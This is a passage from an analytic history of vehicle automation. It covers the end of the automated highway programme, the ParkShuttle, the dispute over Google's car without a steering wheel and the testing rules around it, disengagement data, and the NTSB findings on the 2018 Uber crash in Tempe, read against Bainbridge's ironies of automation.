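In early 1997, before the demonstration, the department signalled a move towards technologies it could introduce sooner, such as collision warnings. In December it announced that it would withdraw the consortium's funding. The 1991 law had just expired, which left research short of money.

Thorpe and colleagues, who had built the Carnegie Mellon vehicles, wrote that the programme was on schedule and within budget, and blamed the withdrawal on changes in politics and funding priorities. The Transportation Research Board's committee supported the withdrawal. It judged that nobody could settle on a national system in seven years, and that the consortium could not objectively evaluate automated highways while also promoting them.

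The committee's account of the lanes is the more convincing explanation, because more money would not have solved the lane problem. The capacity gains required dedicated lanes, but many state officials doubted they could justify the expense of reserving lanes for a few specially equipped cars. Without the lanes, drivers had less reason to buy the equipment. Letting equipped cars share lanes with ordinary traffic avoided this problem but gave up the extra capacity. The consortium continued to consider mixed traffic despite its own discouraging results.

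Location also limited the safety benefits. Urban interstates, the most likely sites, carried nearly 15 percent of American traffic but had only 5 percent of fatal crashes. Carmakers and insurers worried about liability, since a crash once blamed on the driver might be blamed on a fault in the product or the road. The committee also found that the consortium had given little attention to how people would work with the machines, although Congress had specifically asked for such research.

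In the summer of 1997, the consortium postponed its choice of a national system and looked for uses that could come sooner. Its list included buses moving through maintenance yards, vehicles shifting containers inside terminals, and passenger shuttles on dedicated routes. In most of these cases, one organisation could control both the route and the vehicles.

### A shuttle with its own track

The Dutch ParkShuttle put this last idea into public service. Since 1999, small driverless buses have linked a metro station in Rotterdam with the Rivium business park in neighbouring Capelle aan den IJssel. They navigate by magnets in the surface of a separate track, and barriers stop other traffic where the track crosses a street. Several airports already had driverless shuttles, but those ran on fixed guideways.

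The ParkShuttle entered service and the PATH platoon did not, although both used magnets to steer in much the same way. The shuttle's operator runs a small fleet on a short route at modest speed. It can inspect every vehicle, and a shuttle that stops on its track mostly causes a delay. An automated highway would have had to accept cars maintained by thousands of private owners, at speeds and spacings where one failure could involve a whole platoon. Check-in was an attempt to give the highway some of the control over vehicles that the shuttle's operator already has. Thorpe and colleagues made a similar point about buses that steer along concrete rails, which they thought worked best with one entrance, one exit and a well-maintained fleet.

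Modifying a road can remove the need for a driver, but only on the modified stretch. The American plan kept a driver in every car because each journey would begin and end on ordinary streets, where someone had to drive. The ParkShuttle never needed a driver's seat because its passengers walk to their offices from the last stop.

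## Google's car and the dispute over the steering wheel

Unlike the ParkShuttle's operator, Google could not inspect or rebuild the roads it wanted to use. Its cars had to cope with ordinary traffic, so the project began in 2009 with a trained person at the wheel of every car. In 2014 Google built a car without a steering wheel, but California's rules required it to add one.

### From trained drivers to commuters

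Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*, told a US Senate committee that he had led the technical work since 2009. He had earlier been technology director of the team that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a driverless-vehicle contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, his engineers first aimed to drive 100,000 miles on public roads and complete ten difficult 100-mile routes through California. They did both in about 18 months and then worked on motorways. Mistakes are more serious there, but motorways are easier to model than city streets because all the traffic moves one way.

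The people in these cars were employees whose job was to watch. One of them, Allysa Bowman, said in the radio report *Letting Go of the Wheel* (Henn, 2015) that she had been "not driving" for almost three years.

In the autumn of 2012 Google tried the system on volunteers from outside the team, all of them Google employees. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written by Google and still published by Waymo, the company that the project later became, describes the trial. The volunteers used Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute, switching the system on once they had merged and settled into a lane. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew that a camera was filming them.

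The people who used the car liked it a great deal. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook after work. But the recordings showed people who had stopped watching the road. One man turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

Google concluded that people trust a machine very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It also cited studies in which drivers needed five to 17 seconds to take back control. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers nearly 500 metres in 17 seconds. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that needed no human intervention.

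The trial is weak evidence. Google did not publish the number of volunteers or how often they looked away, and it described the trial three years later, while it was pressing regulators to allow cars without drivers. It reported no test of a car that monitored its driver's eyes and responded. Still, the volunteers had more reasons to stay alert than an ordinary owner would, because they had promised to watch the road, worked for the company that asked them to, and were on camera.

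### A car without a wheel

In May 2014 Google showed a small two-seat prototype with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Google's *Just press go* explained that the car did not need them because its software and sensors did all the driving. Dezeen reported that Google planned to build about a hundred of the vehicles and to test early versions with manual controls.

The employee trial suggests that engineers should not rely on the person in the seat, but that alone does not justify removing the steering wheel, which someone paying attention could still use. Urmson gave a further reason in 99% Invisible's *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)*, a podcast episode on automation. He argued that people expect to do something with a steering wheel if they have one, and that removing it avoids confusion over who is in control. Google later told regulators more bluntly that passengers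 might try to override the software's decisions and make the car less safe.

This is a real danger, as the Nagoya crash showed. But it justifies removing the wheel only if the car is usually right when it and the passenger disagree. Removing the wheel stops a frightened passenger from interfering with a car that is driving safely, but it also stops a passenger from steering around a cyclist the sensors missed.

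The prototype still had a simpler override. One button made the car pull over, and a large red one marked stop sat between the seats under a plastic shield. Urmson told Henn that the red button was like the one in an elevator, which he had never pressed but found comforting. The software also limited the car to 25 miles an hour, which ruled out motorways. At that speed a vehicle has about a seventh of the kinetic energy it has at 65, and on a quiet street, stopping is usually an acceptable response to a problem.

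### The rules for testing

When Google showed the prototype, both the federal government and California expected a person at the controls. In its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, issued in May 2013, the federal road safety agency NHTSA advised states to permit self-driving cars only for testing. It strongly recommended that a licensed driver sit in the driver's seat, ready to take control. The driver should be able to do this immediately by a simple method such as pressing a button, and also by using the brake, accelerator or steering wheel.

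NHTSA was cautious because it knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver ready to take over, and it thought it too early to write technical standards for vehicles that were still changing. Without a test that could show a car was safe, a trained person was the only protection it could specify for other road users. The agency was less certain about the long run, and it planned to research whether a driver should be able to override the system "always or when appropriate".

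California had already begun to write its own rules. Governor Jerry Brown signed the state's self-driving car law at Google's headquarters on 25 September 2012, and it called for regulations before January 2015, according to Fortune (2016). The law covered vehicles "with or without the presence of a driver inside", so it left the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to decide whether they needed a steering wheel. The DMV split the regulations into rules for testing, which took effect in September 2014, and rules for public use, which were to follow.

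The testing rules required a driver who could take control from behind a steering wheel. The prototypes that reached the streets of Mountain View in the summer of 2015 therefore carried safety drivers and had a removable steering wheel, accelerator and brake pedal, as Urmson (2015) announced in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*. This was a modest burden for a prototype, but other machines could not comply. Brad Templeton, who was working on delivery robots for the company Starship, complained in Brad Ideas' *California DMV regulations may kill the state's robocar lead* that the rule shut out robots the size of a breadbox.

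### Whether people and software should take turns

By then the question had reached the general press. In April 2015, Michael Nees, a psychologist at Lafayette College, made the case for keeping a human driver in *Can cars ever really be driverless?*, which the World Economic Forum republished without endorsing. Nees argued that automation always fails some of the time, and that even a very low failure rate produces many failures across hundreds of millions of vehicles. He pointed to a car built by the supplier Delphi that had just crossed the United States, driving itself for 99 percent of the way. Its engineers had to step in for things that any long trip might include, like a police car on the shoulder and oddly painted lines at roadworks. They were also watching only one car, and no company can send a team of engineers with every car it sells.

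Google had patented a system that would let a stuck car call a remote centre for help. Nees thought that intervention by the driver was still the best remedy, even though he wrote that people are poorly suited to watching a machine for rare errors and that drivers may need up to 40 seconds to return to normal driving after taking over. He wanted designers to address these weaknesses with warnings that drivers could see, hear and feel, and with cars that handed back some of the driving at regular intervals to keep people in practice.

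Hod Lipson, an engineer at Columbia University, and the writer Melba Kurman took the opposite view in Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, an extract from their book. They accept that people and machines can work well together, as surgeons do with robotic arms, but only if each has a clear and constant job. In the gradual approach that carmakers preferred, the driving would pass back and forth, and the person would have to take over at the sound of a beep. Each might then leave a problem to the other. Driving is also tedious, so people gladly hand it over, and those who seldom drive will lose the skill they need in an emergency.

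Lipson and Kurman's main example is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the probes that measured the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The surprised crew mishandled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The crash shows how badly a sudden handover can go, but it is weaker evidence for removing drivers. The autopilot could not keep flying without reliable airspeed readings, and an aircraft, unlike a car, cannot stop, so the pilots were the only fallback.

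They also describe an experiment in which researchers from Virginia Tech put 12 people on a test track in cars that could steer within a lane and keep their distance. With the steering system on, seven of the 12 watched a DVD for part of the trip, and three read. The researchers had supplied the films and reading matter, and one of them sat in the car watching a DVD himself. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when someone makes distraction easy, but not how often they would watch films or read on their own commute. The larger studies of vigilance in the next section are better evidence.

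Both sides expect a driver with nothing to do to stop paying attention, so they agree about people more than their titles suggest. They disagree about what should catch the failures that remain, and neither case is complete. Nees had to hope that better displays would turn drivers from poor monitors into adequate ones. Lipson and Kurman relied on software that would keep improving, and said little about what a car with no driver should do when it fails. A car that detected its own faults and stopped in an acceptable place would answer much of Nees's objection without the driver, but in 2015 nobody had shown the public a car that could do so reliably.

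### California's draft of December 2015

The DMV sided with keeping a human driver in the draft rules for public use that it published on 16 December, when the rules were almost a year overdue. Every car would need a licensed driver on board who also held a special certificate (California DMV, *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations*, 2015). This person would have to monitor the car at all times, be able to take over immediately, and be responsible for any traffic violation. The car would also need a steering wheel (Pritchard, *Eye on safety, California sets rules for self-driving cars*, 2015). An outside organisation would test each model, and for the first three years manufacturers could lease the cars to the public but not sell them.

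The draft excluded cars that could run without a driver. The DMV first wanted manufacturers to gain more experience testing driverless vehicles on public roads, and promised separate rules for them later. This order was reasonable, since a mistake would harm people who had never agreed to the experiment. But California's testing rules still required a driver in every car, so manufacturers could not gain experience there of running cars without one. The draft also relied on ordinary customers to supervise the car constantly, which Google's own employees had failed to do.

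Google said it was "gravely disappointed" and complained of a "ceiling" on fully self-driving cars (Chapman, 2015, *California proposes rules for self-driving cars*). In a post quoted in The Next Web's *Google hits back in attempt to stop DMV passing 'perplexing' driverless car* (2015), Urmson objected that drivers could not be trusted to "dip in and out" of driving and that the rule shut out people who need to get around but cannot drive. According to WFDD's *Google Makes The Case For A Hands-Off Approach To Self-Driving Cars*, a Google engineer compared the required driver to a steering wheel in the back of a cab.

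The argument for access does not depend on how attentive drivers are. A blind person, or someone too frail to hold a licence, gains nothing from a car that needs a licensed driver on board, and a steering wheel does not protect such a passenger. Google had mentioned older people without car keys when it first showed the prototype, and it listed access among its reasons for giving up on shared control. Waymo later announced that Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, had ridden alone through Austin, Texas, in October 2015, in a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. Access does not make a car safe, and a regulator may ask people to wait until it is. But waiting mostly harms the people whom the present arrangement already serves worst.

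Others were divided over the rules. The state's lieutenant governor, Gavin Newsom, warned that they might drive the industry elsewhere, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Bryant Walker Smith told Pritchard that they were "fantastic news for Texas". The carmakers' association did not criticise them publicly, perhaps because its members were adding automation gradually and had no immediate plan to sell a car without a steering wheel. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, supported the DMV and could soon use Google's own figures in its argument.

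### What the disengagement counts show

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. These are occasions when automated driving ends because the technology has failed, or because safety requires the test driver to take over. Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015, when its cars drove themselves for 424,331 miles on the state's public roads. It listed 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the car detected a fault and handed over control, and in the other 69 the driver stepped in without a prompt. Google sorted them by cause:

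| Cause | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| The car misperceived its surroundings | 119 |
| Software fault | 80 |
| Unwanted manoeuvre by the car | 55 |
| Hardware fault | 39 |
| Reckless behaviour by another road user | 23 |
| Weather | 13 |
| Wrong prediction of what others would do | 8 |
| Roadworks | 3 |
| Emergency vehicle | 1 |

Google then replayed the 69 driver interventions in a simulator to see what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. In 13 of them, the car would have touched another object. The drivers' average response time was 0.84 seconds.

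In Consumer Watchdog's *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel*, John Simpson asked how Google could propose a car with no wheel, brakes or driver after such results. He had a strong case for the cars of 2015. Thirteen contacts in 424,331 miles is one in about 32,600, so someone who drove 15,000 miles a year would have had one roughly every two years, not counting whatever might have followed the 272 faults.

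Google replied that its cars were improving. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times* reported that the distance between handovers caused by a detected fault rose from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 a year later. Nees's point about scale still applies to the better figure. Lipson and Kurman quote an estimate that Americans drive 3 trillion miles a year. At one handover every 5,318 miles, that would mean more than 500 million handovers a year.

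The count also depends on the company doing the counting. Google's cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and the company used its simulator to decide which of the drivers' interventions had been necessary for safety. The simulations relied on assumptions about what other road users would have done. Google stressed that it was not trying to keep the number low, because its engineers learned from each disengagement. A company that did want a low number could tell its drivers to wait longer before intervening, but that would make the testing more dangerous.

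Comparisons between companies are weaker still. In 2016 nine companies reported 2,578 failures between them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo had only 124 of these, although it drove 635,868 miles, over 95 percent of the total. The other eight therefore averaged at least one failure every 14 miles or so. Waymo was very probably far ahead, but the size of the gap also reflects different roads, stages of development and ideas of what to report. Comparing Waymo with its own past is more reliable. Its cars went from one reported disengagement of any kind in about 1,240 miles in the first period to one in about 5,130 in the second.

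The figures also don't show how an ordinary owner would have coped. The 0.84 seconds came from trained employees on duty, who expected the car to fail and had nothing else to do. A commuter reaching into the back seat would have taken much longer. The report can therefore support both the claim that the car needed a fallback and the claim that its customers could not fill that role.

Some of the handovers also happened only because a driver was there to take over. When a person is ready at the wheel, handing over control is the simplest response to a fault, and engineers have less need to make the car stop itself. A car without a driver would respond differently to the same 272 faults, perhaps by pulling over. Regulators needed to know whether it could do so safely, and a count of handovers does not measure that.

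Finally, the cars had driven far too few miles to show how their death rate compared with the average. More than 32,000 people died on American roads each year, or about one for every 94 million miles driven. If deaths occur at random at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*), which falls below 5 percent only when *rN* exceeds 3. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse than the average. Google's cars were covering about 10,000 miles a week in 2015, a pace at which this would have taken about 540 years.

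A minor crash on 14 February 2016 showed that a human override also doesn't help when the driver makes the same mistake as the software. A Google car in Mountain View moved into the path of a city bus because its software predicted that the bus would give way. According to the company's accident report, the safety driver had seen the bus in the mirror and expected the same thing, so he did not intervene, although he had a steering wheel and a brake.

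### What NHTSA could and could not reinterpret

Federal law was a separate obstacle because it governs the car's parts, whereas California's draft concerned the person in the car. The federal safety standards were written for a driver with hands and feet. Google's prototypes were exempt from most of them because their speed was limited to 25 miles an hour, but a faster successor would have to meet them.

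On 12 November 2015 Urmson asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car that nobody on board could drive. The agency had become more receptive since 2013. In an update to its policy statement, NHTSA (2016) promised to remove obstacles to technology that might save lives. Its reply to Urmson, dated 4 February 2016, went further than many people expected but did not give Google everything it needed.

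The regulations define a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. No occupant of Google's car would fit that description, so NHTSA (2016) reasoned that the driver must be "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was doing the driving, which in this design was the software. The agency also confirmed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

Treating the software as the driver did not show that the car met the standards, because some of them prescribe a physical control. The standard for brakes requires a foot control, so braking by software alone did not comply. NHTSA accepted that the software might be able to stop the car as well as the standard demands, but the agency could not use an interpretation to set aside the rule's plain wording. The same problem arose with headlamps, which the driver must be able to switch by a movement of the hand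 or foot, and with turn signals, which must have a manual means of cancelling them.

Other rules did not mention hands or feet, but NHTSA had no suitable way to test whether Google's car met them. Under one rule, the driver must be able to see behind the car. The software could count as the driver and receive that view from sensors, but the agency had no procedure for checking whether a computer sees well enough. Its test of stability control, the system that helps prevent skids, uses the angle of the steering wheel, and Google's car would have no steering wheel. In such cases NHTSA agreed with Google's reading of the rule but refused to treat the car as compliant until the agency had written a test.

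Either NHTSA would have to amend the standards, which takes years, or Google would have to apply for exemptions by showing that its design was as safe as the rules required. Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, called the interpretation significant but said that manufacturers still had to prove their cars met the standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

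The pedal requirement seems odd for a car driven by software, but it gave NHTSA something it could inspect. Google believed that its software would consistently make the best decision for everyone's safety, and asked the agency to accept a car in which no human could override the software. NHTSA could not verify that belief. Waiving the requirement by letter would have removed something the agency could inspect without replacing it.

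### A licensed person outside the car

The DMV changed its approach within a year. It had held workshops on the draft, where disabled people spoke alongside manufacturers and consumer groups. In September 2016, NHTSA also published a broader policy that divided responsibilities between federal and state governments. The DMV's new draft, *Invitation to Pre-Notice Public Discussions on Proposed Regulations* (2016), adopted SAE's levels. Only a Level 3 car would need a licensed driver. A car without a wheel or pedals could use the roads if it met the federal standards or if NHTSA allowed it to operate without those controls.

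The DMV also removed the circular demand for experience. A manufacturer could now test cars with nobody inside, within stated operating conditions, and had to do so before offering them to the public. It had to explain how it would monitor the cars, train the remote operators, provide a two-way link to any passengers, and give the police a plan for dealing with a car that had no driver. It also had to find and resolve the cause of every unplanned disengagement it had reported, which made better use of the data than comparing totals.

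The DMV began the formal rulemaking in March 2017, and the rules took effect in April 2018. The 2016 draft had required manufacturers to get local authorities' consent for driverless tests, but the final rules favoured the companies by requiring them only to notify the authorities.

Google's project, meanwhile, had become Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2017 Waymo retired the little prototype and concentrated on Chrysler minivans, which had a steering wheel and pedals and could travel at full road speed. Because a car with ordinary controls could meet the existing federal standards, Waymo could leave the driver's seat empty without first persuading NHTSA to rewrite the rule on brakes. Google had argued for years for removing the driver and the steering wheel together, but the law made it much easier to remove the driver first. A later section covers the service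 that followed and the cars that eventually did lose their controls.

In October 2018 Waymo received California's first permit to test cars without anyone at the wheel, in Mountain View and a few nearby cities. According to Streetsblog California's *Driverless Cars Are Coming to Silicon Valley* (2018), a licensed person with proper training still had to monitor the cars at all times and be able to talk to the passengers. The state let the developers decide what counted as proper training.

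## The Tempe crash and the limits of a watching driver

Seven months before Waymo received that permit, on the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The NTSB's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the trained safety driver at the wheel, whose job was to catch such failures, was looking down.

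### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The Volvo was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was dark, but streetlights lit the road.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
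| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; the system treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
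| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; the system registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had been slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not for Herzberg.

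The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path by combining its track so far with a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the track and started again. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving parallel to the car. The software also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

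Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and needlessly. The pause applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the pause the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but no warning prompted her to. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the pause, it braked. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

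The limits probably did more harm than the pause. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. If it had started braking then, but increased its braking only as fast as the limits allowed, a simple calculation suggests it would have reached that point at about 35 mph. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the first instant, which real brakes can't quite do, it would have reached that point at under 20 mph.

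An attentive person would probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 74 metres and 3.9 seconds before impact, as Herzberg was entering the lane beside the car's. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. This figure is cautious because a braking car covers less ground than one at a steady speed, and the true margin was closer to 2.7 seconds. The operator looked up far too late, but then began to steer after about a second, not much slower than the 0.84-second average of Google's test drivers.

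### Safeguards that relied on the operator

Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and had them practise with motorised dummies on a closed course. The company therefore knew about a hazard that its software did not account for, and left the operator to deal with it.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. The final investigation supports this explanation, although Inside Science's *Caution* (2018), a news article written soon after the crash, gives a smoother ride as the reason.

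Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

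Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. After a new tablet made the recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice if she looked at something else.

A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Its checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct, so the true number was probably higher. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

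These decisions look more defensible individually than together. Pausing before braking and switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking are each reasonable if someone is watching the road. But each decision relied on the same driver, and Uber had also removed most of what might have kept her attentive.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The weakness of this arrangement was well known. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described it 35 years earlier in a short paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

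Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over becomes harder because the operator no longer practises. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades. The operator usually has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never learn those skills.

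The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to intervene must act on very little information.

Watching doesn't solve this, because people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. It is also difficult for the operator to judge whether the machine's decisions are right if the machine was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator.

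Better automation makes these problems worse, because operators get less practice and have less reason to watch when a machine seldom fails. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The problems of attention and time apply to Tempe. The problem of skill doesn't, because the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors, and braking for a pedestrian takes no rare skill. Bainbridge's proposed remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person may be able to work out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If nobody can provide one and the consequences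 of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the process should not be built.

When a car is approaching a pedestrian, there are only seconds to respond. Uber's software handled gentle manoeuvres and left the most urgent ones to the operator, which was roughly the opposite of what Bainbridge recommended.

### How attention fades

Bainbridge based her claim about watching on the work of the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known experiment, from the 1940s, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. This supports Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although people still caught most of the double steps.

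Eric Greenlee, a psychologist at Texas Tech University, found a steeper decline among people monitoring the road from a simulated automated car. According to Inside Science, they detected about 80 percent of hazards at the start of the drive and 50 percent by the end, and their reactions slowed. Fear of a real crash might keep people more alert than they are in a simulator. But real roads have long stretches without any hazard, and research cited by the NTSB indicates that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

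The operator in the Tempe crash had brought something else to look at, so it is not a straightforward case of fading attention like that of Mackworth's volunteers, who were trying to watch and failed. She put her phone in the centre console before leaving the garage, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction.

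The NTSB nevertheless treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and, on the previous lap, had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Nobody steering by hand could look down for long without leaving the lane. She chose to look at her phone, but the car's reliability made that seem safe, and Google's employees had behaved similarly on their commutes.

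About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm had signalled that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So she could respond to a clear signal even on a trip when she was barely watching the road. In Tempe the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to give no warning during the one-second pause. The alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away.

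### The reply from aviation

This evidence doesn't show that a human override is useless. Google's simulations suggested that its test drivers had prevented 13 contacts in a little over a year. One of Uber's operators took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and hit a parked car instead, which was very likely the better outcome. Herzberg's death also partly supports the case for a human driver, since an attentive one could have handled a situation that the software's designers had not planned for.

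In *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (2021), an article for the US National Academy of Engineering, Christopher Hart writes that airliners still have pilots because designers cannot satisfactorily answer what happens if the automation fails, or if it meets circumstances they did not anticipate. He considers the second problem much more likely to matter. Hart chaired the NTSB from 2015 to 2017 and discloses that he later advised Uber on resuming its road tests.

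His example is the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had damaged both engines. The pilots had never trained to glide an airliner, land one without power or land one on water, but they did all three and saved the aircraft. Just before touchdown they tried to raise the nose to soften the impact. An automated feature meant to damp an unwanted oscillation limited how far they could raise it, and they could not fully override it, so the aircraft hit the water harder. The designers had presumably never imagined the feature operating during a river landing.

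Two later papers on Bainbridge's work present a similar view of people. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* describes skilled and well-practised people as the last line of defence against inevitable failures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating human variability only as a source of error, because few of the usual safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt.

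But airline pilots train repeatedly for emergencies in simulators, while most drivers never practise taking over from a failing machine. Uber's operators were somewhere in between, with at least three weeks of training and later refresher classes.

Pilots also tend to have more time than drivers. The Hudson crew had about three and a half minutes between the bird strike and landing on the water, which is long enough to discuss a problem and consult a checklist. Even at Nagoya, where the aircraft was already low, about 80 seconds passed between the first mistake and the stall warning. In Tempe, the software detected Herzberg only 5.6 seconds before impact, and in a few seconds a driver can do little more than brake or steer.

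Airliners also carry a second pilot, who can notice when the first has missed something. Uber's test cars had a second person in a roughly similar role until the company removed the position. A second person makes a long lapse like the one in Tempe much less likely, but won't catch every mistake. At Nagoya, both pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing.

Hart accepts that people are poor monitors of reliable systems and that even a vigilant driver cannot watch the road all the time. Good driving includes some glances away, such as checking a mirror. He therefore doesn't claim that a person at the wheel makes a test car safe. He argues that a car without controls must be able to fail safely by itself, and warns that stopping in the lane or at the roadside may not always be the safest response.

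The comparison supports keeping people who are trained, have time to act and work with a colleague. It gives much less support for relying on one bored person behind a steering wheel, and even less for relying on a customer who bought the car to avoid driving.

### Who was held responsible

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which may have been due to drugs impairing her judgement. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, despite signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there, and the city later replaced the bricks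 with rocks.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Uber had a drug-testing policy but never tested this operator, even after the crash. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that the company had become complacent too. It had stopped putting a second person in the car because testing was going well.

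The board does not decide legal guilt. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not criminally charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The criminal case therefore placed responsibility on the operator, who had the least influence over the design. Holding her responsible was reasonable because she had broken a clear rule, and an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But punishing her does little to correct an arrangement in which one lapse of attention could be fatal. Uber had the power to change that arrangement and did so after the crash.

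### How testing changed

Uber stopped road testing everywhere the next day, and Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test a week later. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, Uber's previous limit.

Many of the changes made the software depend less on the operator. Uber's engineers removed the one-second pause, allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision, and let the braking build up four times as fast. The software now kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also changed its radar's frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority, so the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of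 the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time.

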